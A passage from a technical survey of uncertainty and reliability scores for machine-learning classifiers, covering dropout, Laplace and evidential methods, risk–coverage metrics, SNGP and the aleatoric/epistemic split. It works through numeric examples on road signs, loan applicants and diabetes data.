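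*Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same instability as a number of patients. The effective sample size is how many patients just like this one would give an equally precise estimate. It equals p(1 − p)/V, where p is the predicted risk and V is the variance of that prediction. *Effective sample size quantifies uncertainty in individual risk*, a summary on a health-management website, reports a median of 4 for a random forest and 353 for XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees, using data from the same 23,034 patients. At a predicted risk of 0.20, those medians correspond to standard errors of 0.20 and 0.02.

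A prediction can have a large effective sample size and still be inaccurate. If a model gave every patient the overall average risk, each prediction would have an effective sample size of 23,034, but the predictions would not distinguish healthy patients from dying ones.

### Dropout, Laplace and evidential networks

Dropout switches off random units of a network at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this when the trained network makes predictions. The system runs the same image through the network perhaps 30 times, averages the outputs and uses their spread to measure uncertainty. The method needs only one trained network, but each prediction takes many runs. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* reports that the method tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, and that researchers now generally consider it inferior to ensembles and Laplace methods on calibration.

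The spread also depends on the share of units switched off, which the developer chooses. In a single linear layer with fixed weights, raising this share from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the variance of the output by nine, even if the data and the image stay the same.

The Laplace approximation measures how steeply the training loss rises around the trained parameters θ̂. The more gently it rises, the more the parameters could change and still fit the data almost as well. The method describes the plausible values with a Gaussian distribution, N(θ̂, H⁻¹), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ̂, and averages the predictions over that distribution.

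For a large network, H is too big to compute in full, so engineers often apply the method only to the last layer. Each class score then has variance f(x)ᵀΣf(x), where f(x) is the list of features and Σ is the part of H⁻¹ for that class. With a single feature and Σ = 0.01, the standard deviation of the score is 0.1 for a feature value of 1 and 2 for a value of 20. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites work from 2021 in which this version came close to ensembles on calibration with negligible overhead. But this version considers only weights near one solution, and it treats the features as certain. If the earlier layers give an unknown sign the same features as a 50 sign, both get the same uncertainty.

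Evidential networks need only one run to estimate the uncertainty of a prediction. Such a network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2022, *Trustworthiness Evaluation and Trust-Aware Design of CNN Architectures*). In the usual version, the network assigns each class k a non-negative amount of evidence e_k. With K classes and S = Σ_k(e_k + 1), the probability of class k is (e_k + 1)/S and the uncertainty is K/S.

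Suppose there are three classes. Evidence of (0, 0, 0) gives each class a probability of one third and an uncertainty of 1. Evidence of (9, 9, 9) gives the same probabilities but an uncertainty of 0.1. A softmax would produce the same output for an image with no evidence and one with strong but conflicting evidence.

The weakness comes from the training, because a label gives the correct class of an image but not the amount of evidence the image contains. Developers add a penalty that reduces the evidence for wrong classes, and the uncertainty depends partly on the penalty's strength. An uncertainty of 0.1 therefore does not correspond to any particular error rate.

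### Errors on similar cases

Other measures treat the model as a black box and examine its inputs, outputs and errors. Much of the early work concerned regression, in which a model predicts a number. *Automatic selection of reliability estimates for individual regression predictions* (Bosnić and Kononenko, 2010) compared nine estimates across 28 datasets and eight types of model. One estimate was the inverse of the density of training cases around the input. Others used the variance among 50 retrained models, or the difference between the prediction and the average label of the nearest neighbours.

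In one comparison of nine reliability estimates, an estimate counted as successful if it had a statistically significant positive correlation with the size of the error. The best one, which combined variance and neighbours' labels, succeeded in 54% of the 224 combinations of dataset and model. Density did poorly with every type of model. Testing all nine on part of the data and choosing one for each combination succeeded 73% of the time, but that test included only 15 of the datasets. Averaged over models, the success rate was 81% for a dataset on computer processors and 1% for one on brain size, which had only 20 cases. Even a significant correlation can be too weak to identify which predictions are wrong.

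A second model can learn to predict the first model's errors. The developer records the first model's absolute errors on labelled cases it wasn't trained on, then trains the second model to predict those errors from the inputs. *Improving Reliability Estimation for Individual Numeric Predictions* recommends this approach because the result is easy to interpret. For example, a house valuation might come with an expected error of €20,000. The approach also turns reliability estimation into an ordinary prediction problem, for which good tools exist. But the second model can also be wrong, and its estimates may be worst for houses unlike those in its training data.

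For classifiers, Jiang and colleagues proposed the trust score in 2018. Cheng and colleagues describe it as a measure of agreement between the classifier and a modified nearest-neighbour classifier. After removing isolated training cases, it computes

trust = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class).

If the nearest 50 sign is at distance 2 and the nearest 80 sign is at distance 6, the trust score is 3 for the answer "50" and 0.33 for the answer "80". Distances of 20 and 60 would give the same scores, so the trust score can be high for an input that is far from all the training data.

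### Combining familiarity with local errors

*Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction* (Nicora, Abu-Hanna and Bellazzi, 2022) uses two principles to decide whether to trust a prediction. The input must be close to the training data (the density principle), and the model must have performed well on the most similar training cases (the local fit principle). *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024) applies the local fit principle with a rule that flags a weather forecast if the average error on the three nearest training cases reaches twice the 90th percentile of all training errors.

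Shahbazi and Asudeh, in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, replace the model's errors with disagreement among the labels of similar cases. Suppose a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant will repay. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the distance from the applicant to the tenth-nearest past applicant. Suppose it is larger than the corresponding distance for 95% of past applicants. If the bank expects 10% of its data to be outliers, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the outlier probability is P_o = Φ((0.95 − 0.90)/0.10) = 0.69, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
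2. Look at what those ten neighbours did. If eight repaid and two defaulted, the entropy of their labels is P_u = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72.
3. Combine the two. The strong measure of distrust is P_o × P_u = 0.50, and the weak measure is P_o + P_u − P_o × P_u = 0.91.

Neither result is the probability that the prediction is wrong. If the new applicant behaved like the ten neighbours, "will repay" would be wrong 20% of the time, although P_u is 0.72. P_o also has a ceiling. With these settings, every applicant farther away than all past cases receives Φ(1) = 0.84, no matter how much farther. The calculation never uses the bank's model, so a good model and a bad one would trigger the same warning. Shahbazi and Asudeh present their measures as a complement to those based on the model.

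In their tests, high distrust was associated with poor performance. On census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, the strong measure had a correlation of −0.88 with accuracy. Accuracy can only be calculated for groups, so this correlation is between ranges of the measure and the accuracy in each range. It would probably be weaker for individual people. The researchers also moved outliers from the training data to the test data, which may have made those cases harder to predict, but the results were consistent when they split the data another way.

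Storing past cases can be a problem if the data are medical records. *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2024) presents relAI, a tool that does not need the records after training. For density, it uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct familiar inputs well, so a large reconstruction error marks an input as unfamiliar.

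To assess local fit, the developers make artificial cases by adding random noise to the training cases. They label an artificial case "reliable" if the classifier is accurate enough on the real training cases nearest to it, and they train a second classifier to predict that label. The hospital receives the autoencoder and the second classifier, and relAI marks a prediction as reliable only if it passes both checks. Peracchio and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on a model that predicts the progression of multiple sclerosis.

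A large deep network may classify all its training cases correctly, in which case the local check would label every artificial case "reliable". To avoid this, the developer would have to measure local accuracy on labelled cases kept out of training.

The MRIP indicator (model reliability for individual prediction) makes the choice of group explicit. Zhang and Bose (2024), in *Reliability estimation for individual predictions in machine learning systems*, define it for regression as the probability that the difference between prediction and observation falls within a small interval when the input varies within a preset distance. In symbols,

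MRIP(x) = P(|y(x′) − ŷ(x′)| ≤ ε), for inputs x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ δ,

where y is the observed value, ŷ is the prediction, ε is the tolerated error and δ is the size of the neighbourhood.

Suppose a model predicts journey times, and ten labelled trips lie within δ of a new one. The errors on those trips are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 15 minutes. The estimated MRIP is 0.6 with a tolerance ε of 5 minutes and 0.9 with a tolerance of 10 minutes. A smaller δ might leave only four trips, with errors of 1, 3, 7 and 9 minutes, and the estimate with the 5-minute tolerance would then be 0.5. An MRIP of 0.9 therefore means little unless the developer also states ε and δ.

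MRIP has the same form as an older engineering measure by Rebba and Mahadevan. *Quantitative model validation techniques* (2012) describes that measure as the probability that a prediction and an observation differ by less than ε, and uses it to accept or reject a whole model. The interval can be asymmetric, so an engineer could tolerate a predicted load that is slightly too high but not one that is slightly too low.

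Because estimating MRIP for each new input takes a lot of computation, Zhang and Bose train a second model to predict it directly from the input. They also propose a method for choosing the value below which the system should abstain. A drawback is that the second model returns a number even for unfamiliar inputs with no labelled cases within δ, where the data provide no direct estimate.

### Input risk inside reliability scores

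Several of these scores measure input risk, at least in part, although their names suggest only reliability. Bosnić and Kononenko's density estimate measures only input risk. In relAI, the autoencoder can reject an unusual patient even if the classifier is right, and Shahbazi and Asudeh's weak measure can be high only because an applicant is unusual. Last-layer Laplace uncertainty tends to grow when the features point in directions that were rare in training. Ensemble members often disagree about unfamiliar inputs because training did not constrain their predictions there. SNGP is a type of network designed to make its output depend on distance from the training data. Softmax confidence and the trust score do not directly measure how far an input is from the training data.

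Including input risk can help because unfamiliar inputs are often harder to classify. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) examined a toy classifier that was wrong most often, and least confident, on inputs far from the patterns used to select it, though this is evidence from only one model.

Labelled errors can be used to decide how much weight to give input risk. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) does this for a model that distinguishes Parkinson's disease from related disorders, estimating the probability of error from six quantities. Three describe the prediction: its entropy, the closeness of the top two classes and the disagreement between models. The other three describe missing data, including how much the prediction changes under different assumptions about the missing values. The fitting procedure rules out negative weights, so more missing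 information can never lower the estimated probability of error.

A single combined score can leave an operator unsure what to do. If a road-sign system reports low reliability, the operator might need to clean the camera or retrain the network. Displaying the score's separate parts as well, as Shahbazi and Asudeh propose for loans, makes that choice easier.

### The error that remains at each answer rate

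A reliability score is useful if refusing the cases with the worst scores leaves fewer errors among the rest. To test this, researchers sort labelled cases from most to least reliable. Let e_(i) be 1 if the i-th answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Among the first k of N answers, the error rate is

R_k = (1/k) Σ_{i≤k} e_(i),

and the answer rate is k/N. The graph of one against the other is the risk–coverage curve, in which "coverage" means the answer rate. *ShiftGuard* (2026) computes the area under the curve, AURC, as the average of R_k over all k. Lower is better.

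Suppose a model gives five answers which, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The error rates for the top one, two, three, four and five answers are 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.40. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of these rates, 0.20. A perfect ranking would put both errors last and give an AURC of 0.13.

AURC also depends on how accurate the network is. A network that is wrong 2% of the time and assigns its confidence at random has an AURC of about 0.020. A network that is wrong 20% of the time but ranks its errors perfectly has an AURC of about 0.021, which is slightly worse. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) therefore subtracts the best AURC possible at the network's error rate. The result is zero for a perfect ranking, which allows fairer comparisons between networks of different accuracy.

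AURC also gives too much weight to the few most confident answers. If a network makes one error in 100 answers and that error has the highest confidence, the AURC is 0.052, about five times the overall error rate. A newer measure, AUGRC, counts wrong answers as a share of all cases, including those the system refuses, so in this example it is 0.01.

Both measures include answer rates that nobody would use in their averages. A clinic with enough staff to review 20% of its scans needs to know the error rate when the model answers the other 80%. *ShiftGuard* therefore also reports the error rate at answer rates of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

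Like AUROC, these measures depend only on the order of the cases, so none of them measures calibration. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* observes that researchers usually study calibration and abstention separately. Studies of calibration tend to omit the error at different answer rates, and studies of abstention tend not to check whether the confidences are numerically accurate. A clinic may need both a good ranking, to choose which scans to review, and accurate probabilities, to weigh the harm of a missed cancer against that of an unnecessary biopsy. Conformal prediction serves a different purpose, since it can guarantee an average rate of success under stated assumptions.

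### Recent comparisons

The more elaborate scores do not always rank errors better. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) compared three scores on ultrasound images of thyroid lumps.

| Score | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Variance among networks | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| Mutual information | 0.045 | 0.030 |

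Softmax confidence did best on both measures, and mutual information was worse than either alternative by more than chance would explain. A likely reason is that, as with image B, mutual information is low when all the networks make similarly uncertain predictions for an ambiguous image. The result suggests that disagreement between networks is, on its own, a poor basis for deciding which familiar scans to send to a doctor. Ensembles can still be useful, because averaging several networks can improve softmax confidence.

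*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared a wider range of methods, including ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, last-layer Laplace and evidential networks, on ten image datasets. No method performed best on all ten, and most of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty in the results. A developer therefore has little reason to use an ensemble of five networks without first testing whether it outperforms a single network on their task.

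*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses a suitable design for testing whether a new score improves on simpler ones. Its baseline combines two scores that take little compute. One is how far the output is from the decision threshold, and the other is how much predictions differ across slightly altered copies of the same X-ray. The study then adds a score from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and measures the change in AUROC and AURC. A new score may rank errors well by itself but add nothing to the baseline if it picks out the same cases.

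## Can one uncertainty score do both jobs?

A system that scores unfamiliar inputs and doubtful predictions separately needs two thresholds and a rule for cases where the scores disagree. A single score that rose in both situations would be simpler to use. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, argue for such a score by treating prediction as a game against nature. On inputs like the training data, the network has learned how probable each answer is. On all other inputs, nature may choose the correct answer in whatever way hurts the network most. If the Brier score measures the damage, the network's best strategy is

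p(y|x) = q · p_in(y|x) + (1 − q) · 1/K,

where q is the probability that the input belongs to the training domain, p_in(y|x) is the learned probability of answer y, and K is the number of classes.

With ten classes of sign and a learned probability of 0.9 for "50", the confidence is 0.9 if the sign certainly belongs to the domain. If the probability q that it belongs is only 0.4, the confidence falls to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. A familiar sign that is hard to read could also get 0.42, so an operator cannot tell from the score whether the sign is unfamiliar or hard to read.

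The argument rests on a worst-case assumption about unfamiliar inputs. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, acknowledge that real inputs are often easier than this. If a network has learned the class "truck" and is given an unfamiliar pickup truck, predicting "truck" is better than spreading probability evenly over all the classes.

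An ordinary classifier has no estimate of q. Its confidence depends on how far an input's features lie from the boundaries between classes, and an input can be far from every boundary and also from all the training data.

### Keeping unfamiliar inputs apart

Liu and colleagues propose the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It limits how much a network's hidden layers distort distances and replaces the output layer with one whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

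The hidden layers matter because of feature collapse, in which a network gives different inputs nearly the same features. A network that only has to tell 30 speed-limit signs from 50 signs can ignore everything except the first digit. It may then give a 3.5-tonne weight-limit sign the same features as a 30 sign, and no output layer can separate the two.

To rule this out, the features h should satisfy a two-sided condition for every pair of inputs:

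L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′),

where d is the distance between the inputs and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse. The upper bound stops a small disturbance of the input from causing a large change in the features.

Spectral normalization provides only the upper bound. The spectral norm λ of a layer's weight matrix W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a difference between inputs. After each training step, the method replaces W with cW/λ if λ exceeds a chosen limit c. For example, if a layer multiplies one feature by 3 and another by 0.5, its spectral norm is 3. With c = 0.9, normalization reduces these factors to 0.9 and 0.15. Inputs that differ only in the second feature now produce outputs that are closer together than before. A layer whose weights are all zero would also satisfy the limit, even though it gives every input the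 same features.

The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that h(x) = x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most α, with α below 1, it can never cancel the whole difference between two inputs. By the triangle inequality,

(1 − α) · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α) · d(x, x′).

These bounds multiply across layers. With three such layers and α = 0.9, the network may shrink a distance to a thousandth or stretch it almost sevenfold, so the guarantee is weak even when it applies.

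The proof often does not apply in practice, because it requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input, and most networks reduce the number. Liu and colleagues consider strict preservation of distance impossible for such networks and probably undesirable, since a very tight limit pushes each layer towards copying its input. Their method therefore treats the limit c as a setting to tune. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) also found that SNGP does not normalize the batch-normalization layers, which rescale features during training. In trained networks, these layers could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12.

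The condition also depends on the choice of distance. Moving a speed limit sign slightly to one side in an image can change more pixel values than turning its 30 into an 80, so preserving pixel distances between images doesn't necessarily preserve differences in meaning.

Still, the constraints seem to help. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two types of classifier with distance-sensitive output layers on CIFAR-10 and tested whether they could detect photographs of house numbers. Without the constraints, the AUROCs were 0.498 and 0.876, and with them, both were about 0.96. The constrained networks also had a different design, which may account for part of the gain.

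### From distance to variance

A Gaussian process gives each class score a variance that depends on the training inputs nearby. SNGP measures closeness in feature space with the kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²/2), which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart. With a single noise-free training example at distance r, the variance of the score is 1 − exp(−r²), which is 0 at the example, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2.

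An exact calculation compares every training example with every other. For the 87,230 records in one dataset discussed below, the table of comparisons would have 7.6 billion entries. SNGP therefore approximates the kernel with random Fourier features:

Φ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(W h(x) + b).

The method draws the weights W and offsets b at random once and then leaves them fixed. D is the number of random features, 1,024 in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Multiplying the lists Φ(x) and Φ(x′) entry by entry and adding the products gives approximately k(x, x′). The output layer is now an ordinary linear layer on Φ, and a Laplace approximation gives its uncertainty. For class k,

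Σ_k⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p_ik(1 − p_ik) Φ_i Φ_iᵀ and var_k(x) = Φ(x)ᵀ Σ_k Φ(x),

where the sum runs over the training examples and p_ik is the probability the network gives class k for example i. Training examples with features like those of x reduce the variance, and if there are none the variance stays near its maximum of about 1.

The factor p(1 − p) makes the variance smaller when the network's predicted probabilities are closer to 0.5. For example, if 100 training examples have the same features as x and the network gave each a probability of 0.5, the variance is 1/(1 + 100 × 0.25) = 0.04. If it gave each a probability of 0.99, the variance is about 0.50. Low variance therefore means that the training data fixed the score near this input, not that the classes are easy to tell apart there.

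A more serious fault of the approximation is that, with a fixed number of random features, enough training data eventually reduces the variance everywhere, including in regions with no data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this on a one-dimensional problem. With 1,000 training points, SNGP was very uncertain in a gap between them, but with a million points from the same distribution, it was as certain in the gap as among the data. A variance threshold may therefore need resetting whenever the training set grows.

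SNGP can use the variance in a prediction by dividing the class scores by √(1 + (π/8) · var(x)) before the softmax, which works like a separate temperature for each input. The resulting confidence reflects both how close the competing classes are and how far the input is from the training data. This makes it the closest thing in SNGP to the strategy derived from the game against nature.

In tests by Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, SNGP's two changes, normalization and a Gaussian process, worked better together than separately. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. On corrupted images, it was 0.153 for an ordinary network, 0.178 with normalization alone, 0.175 with the Gaussian process alone and 0.090 with both. An ensemble of ten networks reached 0.087 but took six times as long per image. SNGP also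 separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, slightly better than the ensemble. This is good evidence that one network can improve on both tasks, although calibration does not measure how well a score ranks errors.

### The diabetes and digit experiments

Xue and colleagues apply SNGP to risk management and use its variance, without the class scores, as their only measure of risk. Their main test predicts whether a person has diabetes from American health-survey data. They trained the networks on white non-Hispanic people and used everyone else as the shifted group. Their OOD data, meaning inputs from a completely different distribution, were heart-attack records with artificial features added.

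A second experiment used rotated and rolled test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Rolling shifts an image's pixels so that those pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. The table gives each method's mean uncertainty and SNGP's accuracy.

| Test data | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble | SNGP | SNGP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, no shift | 0.0006 | 0.0007 | 0.0085 | 87.4% |
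| Diabetes, shift | 0.0012 | 0.0046 | 0.0407 | 82.9% |
| Diabetes, OOD | 0.0003 | 0.0032 | 0.0598 | not reported |
| Digits, no shift | 1.9757 | 2.0393 | 0.0048 | 99.2% |
| Digits, shift | 1.5648 | 1.9661 | 0.0088 | 58.2% |
| Digits, OOD | 1.5153 | 1.7324 | 0.0102 | not reported |

Only SNGP's uncertainty rose at every step on both datasets. The uncertainty of the other two methods fell from the shifted data to the OOD data, and on the digits it was highest for the unaltered images. The columns use different scales, so only the trend within each column is meaningful.

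SNGP's accuracy was close to that of an ordinary network. On the shifted diabetes data, all four methods were right in 82.9% or 83.0% of cases. Most people in such a survey do not have diabetes, so a model that always predicted "no" would also have high accuracy. On the shifted digits, the ensemble was right on 67.2% of images and SNGP on 58.2%.

Xue and colleagues report calibration only on the digits. Without shift, the calibration errors of SNGP and the ensemble were almost equal, at 0.0021 and 0.0020. With shift, the errors were 0.162 for SNGP, 0.110 for the ensemble and 0.270 for an ordinary network. An ensemble of SNGP networks did best, at 0.044, but it loses SNGP's computational advantage over the ensemble. On the diabetes data, training took 28 seconds for SNGP and 93 seconds for an ensemble of five.

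### Two thresholds on one score

Xue and colleagues divide the variance into three bands. Below a lower threshold, users may trust the prediction if they can accept the consequences of an error. Between the two thresholds, the decision depends on what is at stake. For example, a doctor would review a possible cancer. Above the upper threshold, the system treats the input as OOD.

The lower threshold comes from Youden's index, which measures how well a threshold separates wrong predictions from right ones:

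J = (share of wrong predictions flagged) + (share of right predictions not flagged) − 1.

Developers calculate J at every threshold on labelled validation data and choose the threshold with the highest J. In this invented example, a network has made 100 predictions, and 10 are wrong.

| Flag if variance exceeds | Wrong predictions flagged | Right predictions flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 9 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 0.40 |
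| 0.010 | 7 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 0.50 |
| 0.020 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 0.30 |

The index selects 0.010. The system then flags 25 predictions, and 3 of the 75 it trusts are wrong.

This choice does not minimize the number of mistakes, although Xue and colleagues describe it as minimizing misclassification. A threshold of 0.010 gives 21 mistakes (3 missed errors and 18 needless flags), while 0.020 gives only 15. Youden's index here weights a missed error nine times as heavily as a needless flag because right predictions are nine times as common as wrong ones. If the network were wrong only once in 100 cases, the ratio would be 99. A hospital should instead set the ratio from the harm done by a missed diagnosis and the cost of a review.

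The upper threshold is the largest variance in the normal validation data. If the validation set has N cases, a new case from the same distribution has at most a 1 in N + 1 chance of exceeding it, so false alarms are rare. But one unusual record in the validation set can raise the threshold, and the procedure doesn't limit how many OOD inputs fall below it.

For diabetes, the two thresholds were 0.010 and 0.034. The shifted group's mean variance was 0.0407, above the upper threshold, even though the network classified about 83% of that group correctly. The rule would therefore probably treat many correct predictions as beyond the model's scope.

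### Distance is not error

The design of the experiments makes the results look stronger than they are. The shifted group differed from the training group in only one of 21 features, race, and Xue and colleagues considered the difference between the distributions insignificant. They therefore added Gaussian noise to the shifted and OOD data to increase the distances between the distributions. The rise in variance shows that SNGP responds to this noise, but not that it would detect the change of population without the noise.

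Their main measure of quality is also partly circular. For each test case, they calculated the average distance to the ten nearest training cases in feature space and correlated it with the variance. On the diabetes data, the correlation was 0.98 for SNGP, 0.27 for the ensemble and 0.08 for dropout. SNGP calculates its variance from distances in that same feature space, so a high correlation confirms that the output layer works as designed. Ensembles and dropout do not calculate uncertainty this way, so their low correlations do not show that they are worse at finding errors.

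The accuracy results give reason to doubt that one score can do both jobs, because a given rise in variance did not correspond to a consistent drop in accuracy. On the diabetes data, the mean variance rose almost fivefold while accuracy fell by 4 percentage points, but on the digits, it rose less than twofold while accuracy fell by 41 points. A direct test would rank the predictions within each group by variance and measure the AUROC for errors, or the error that remains at each answer rate. This would have been possible even for the "OOD" digits, since a rotated or rolled 7 still has the label 7.

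In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested whether the uncertainty from SNGP and similar single-run methods tracks a model's performance as conditions gradually worsen. Many of the methods did poorly on this test, although they detected OOD inputs well. SNGP was a partial exception, as the only method that consistently did better than ordinary softmax entropy when the task was to label every pixel of a street scene.

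### Judging a score by the errors it catches

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue for testing any score meant to catch a classifier's failures against all the common causes of failure together. Researchers usually test OOD detection only on new classes and misclassification detection only on familiar data. Each group can therefore report progress on a score that fails in the other's conditions. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, because it also reflects any change a method makes to the classifier's accuracy.

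A comparison of uncertainty scores on six image datasets covered familiar images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat softmax confidence across all these conditions. For one type of network trained on CIFAR-100, softmax confidence had a lower (better) AURC than the Mahalanobis score on familiar images (0.014 against 0.021) and on unfamiliar varieties of known classes (0.070 against 0.158). But with new classes from CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score did better, at 0.219 against 0.238.

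Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make softmax confidence look worse than it is. At the usual 32-bit precision, a computer rounds many high confidences to exactly 1, which destroys their order. For one accurate network on CIFAR-10, storing more digits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95. Some comparisons in which a new score beat softmax may therefore have used a needlessly weak baseline. They did not test SNGP, so their results do not establish how it would rank.

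### Why the best scores differ

Better engineering may not remove the trade-off, because a network's class prediction can be uncertain even when the image resembles its training data. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores separated ImageNet photographs showing several objects from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Uncertainty about the model's parameters does not solve the problem either. With unlimited training data this uncertainty would vanish, but foreign inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues trained a last layer with a Laplace approximation to recognize airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the layer got worse at detecting foreign images, approaching the performance of an ordinary classifier. SNGP's output layer is also a linear layer with a Laplace approximation, which is consistent with the shrinking variance that van Amersfoort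 and colleagues observed. An exact Gaussian process would stay uncertain far from its data, so this objection applies to the approximation more than to distance-aware scores in general.

Adding the Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence did not reliably help. Li and colleagues found that the sum improved the detection of foreign textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on two other datasets. Both scores fail when a foreign image has the same features as a familiar one.

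*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* makes the conflict precise by deriving the best possible score for each task. For OOD detection, it is the density ratio, p_ood(x)/p_id(x), which measures how much more common an input is in the foreign data than in the familiar data. For deciding when to abstain, it is the model's expected error on the input. For a third task, finding inputs on which the model does worse than it could, it is the regret, which is the model's expected error minus that of the best possible predictor. Many measures of epistemic uncertainty, including mutual information, are estimates of regret.

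Three invented signs show how the best scores can disagree.

| Sign | Density ratio | Model's error | Lowest possible error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In fog, common in training | 0.5 | 42% | 40% | 2% |
| Clear, but poorly learned | 1 | 21% | 1% | 20% |
| At dusk, rare in training | 10 | 1% | 1% | 0% |

An OOD detector should flag the sign at dusk, which the model reads almost perfectly. A system that abstains to avoid errors should refuse to classify the sign in fog. An engineer looking for faults in the model should examine the poorly learned sign. No single ranking puts the right sign first for all three purposes, even though every number in the table is known exactly.

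*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* proves that the best rule for limiting both errors and regret uses a weighted sum, (1 − λ)A + λE, where A is the lowest possible error, E is the regret and λ lies between 0.5 and 1. The sum does not include the density ratio, which depends only on how often inputs occur, not on what the model predicts for them.

The paper also compared 14 methods, including SNGP, on photographs each labelled by about 50 people, which made it possible to estimate the regret. The methods' rankings by OOD detection and by regret were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.18 for similar foreign images and 0.04 for very different ones. With other loss measures, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.53. On a dataset of faces labelled by apparent age, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47, so the two tasks sometimes favour the same methods. The rankings by regret and by success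 at abstaining were much closer, with a correlation of 0.96 on the first dataset.

A single score can be adequate where unfamiliar inputs are also the ones the model gets wrong, but developers have to check this with labelled errors collected under the conditions of use. Using two scores need not require much more computation. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gets both from one network with spectral normalization. It measures familiarity by the density of the features and ambiguity between classes by the softmax output. The method outperformed SNGP on several tests of out-of-distribution detection.

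## Do aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separate the two?

A developer who wants two scores instead of one could try the obvious pair, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Most methods that estimate uncertainty can divide it into these two parts, which many authors call "data uncertainty" and "model uncertainty". The names suggest that aleatoric uncertainty measures the risk in the input and epistemic uncertainty measures the reliability of the model. If so, a car could clean its camera when aleatoric uncertainty was high and hand over to the driver when epistemic uncertainty was high.

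The names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are misleading because the distinction depends on whether better knowledge could remove the uncertainty, not on whether it comes from the input or the model. An unknown road sign causes epistemic uncertainty and fog that hides a sign's digits causes aleatoric uncertainty, although both come from the input. If a network misreads a clear 50 sign because the network has too few parameters, the uncertainty is also epistemic, although nothing is wrong with the input.

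Both input problems and the causes of error can therefore be aleatoric or epistemic, so neither kind of uncertainty alone measures how reliable a prediction is. "Data uncertainty" also doesn't measure the noise in a single recording. Engineers have to propagate that noise through the network in a separate calculation.

### Dividing an ensemble's entropy

For classifiers, the usual division rearranges the earlier formula for the mutual information I of an ensemble:

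H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I.

The left side, the entropy of the averaged prediction, is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual networks' predictions is the aleatoric estimate, and the mutual information is the epistemic one. Suppose two networks choose between "50" and "80". The table gives the results in bits.

| Probability of "50" from each network | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
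|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the first row, all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric, which is correct if fog has hidden the digits. But two networks would also produce this row if they gave equal probabilities because they had learned nothing about this kind of sign. In the second row, each network gives a different class a probability close to 1, so almost all the uncertainty is epistemic.

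A clean 50 sign should produce the third row. A sign that neither network was trained on, such as a 5-tonne weight limit, can also produce it if both networks learned from the same pictures to rely on the first digit. Both would then be wrong with almost no uncertainty of either kind. The calculation uses only the networks' outputs, so it cannot distinguish this case from the clean 50 sign.

### The two estimates tend to rise together

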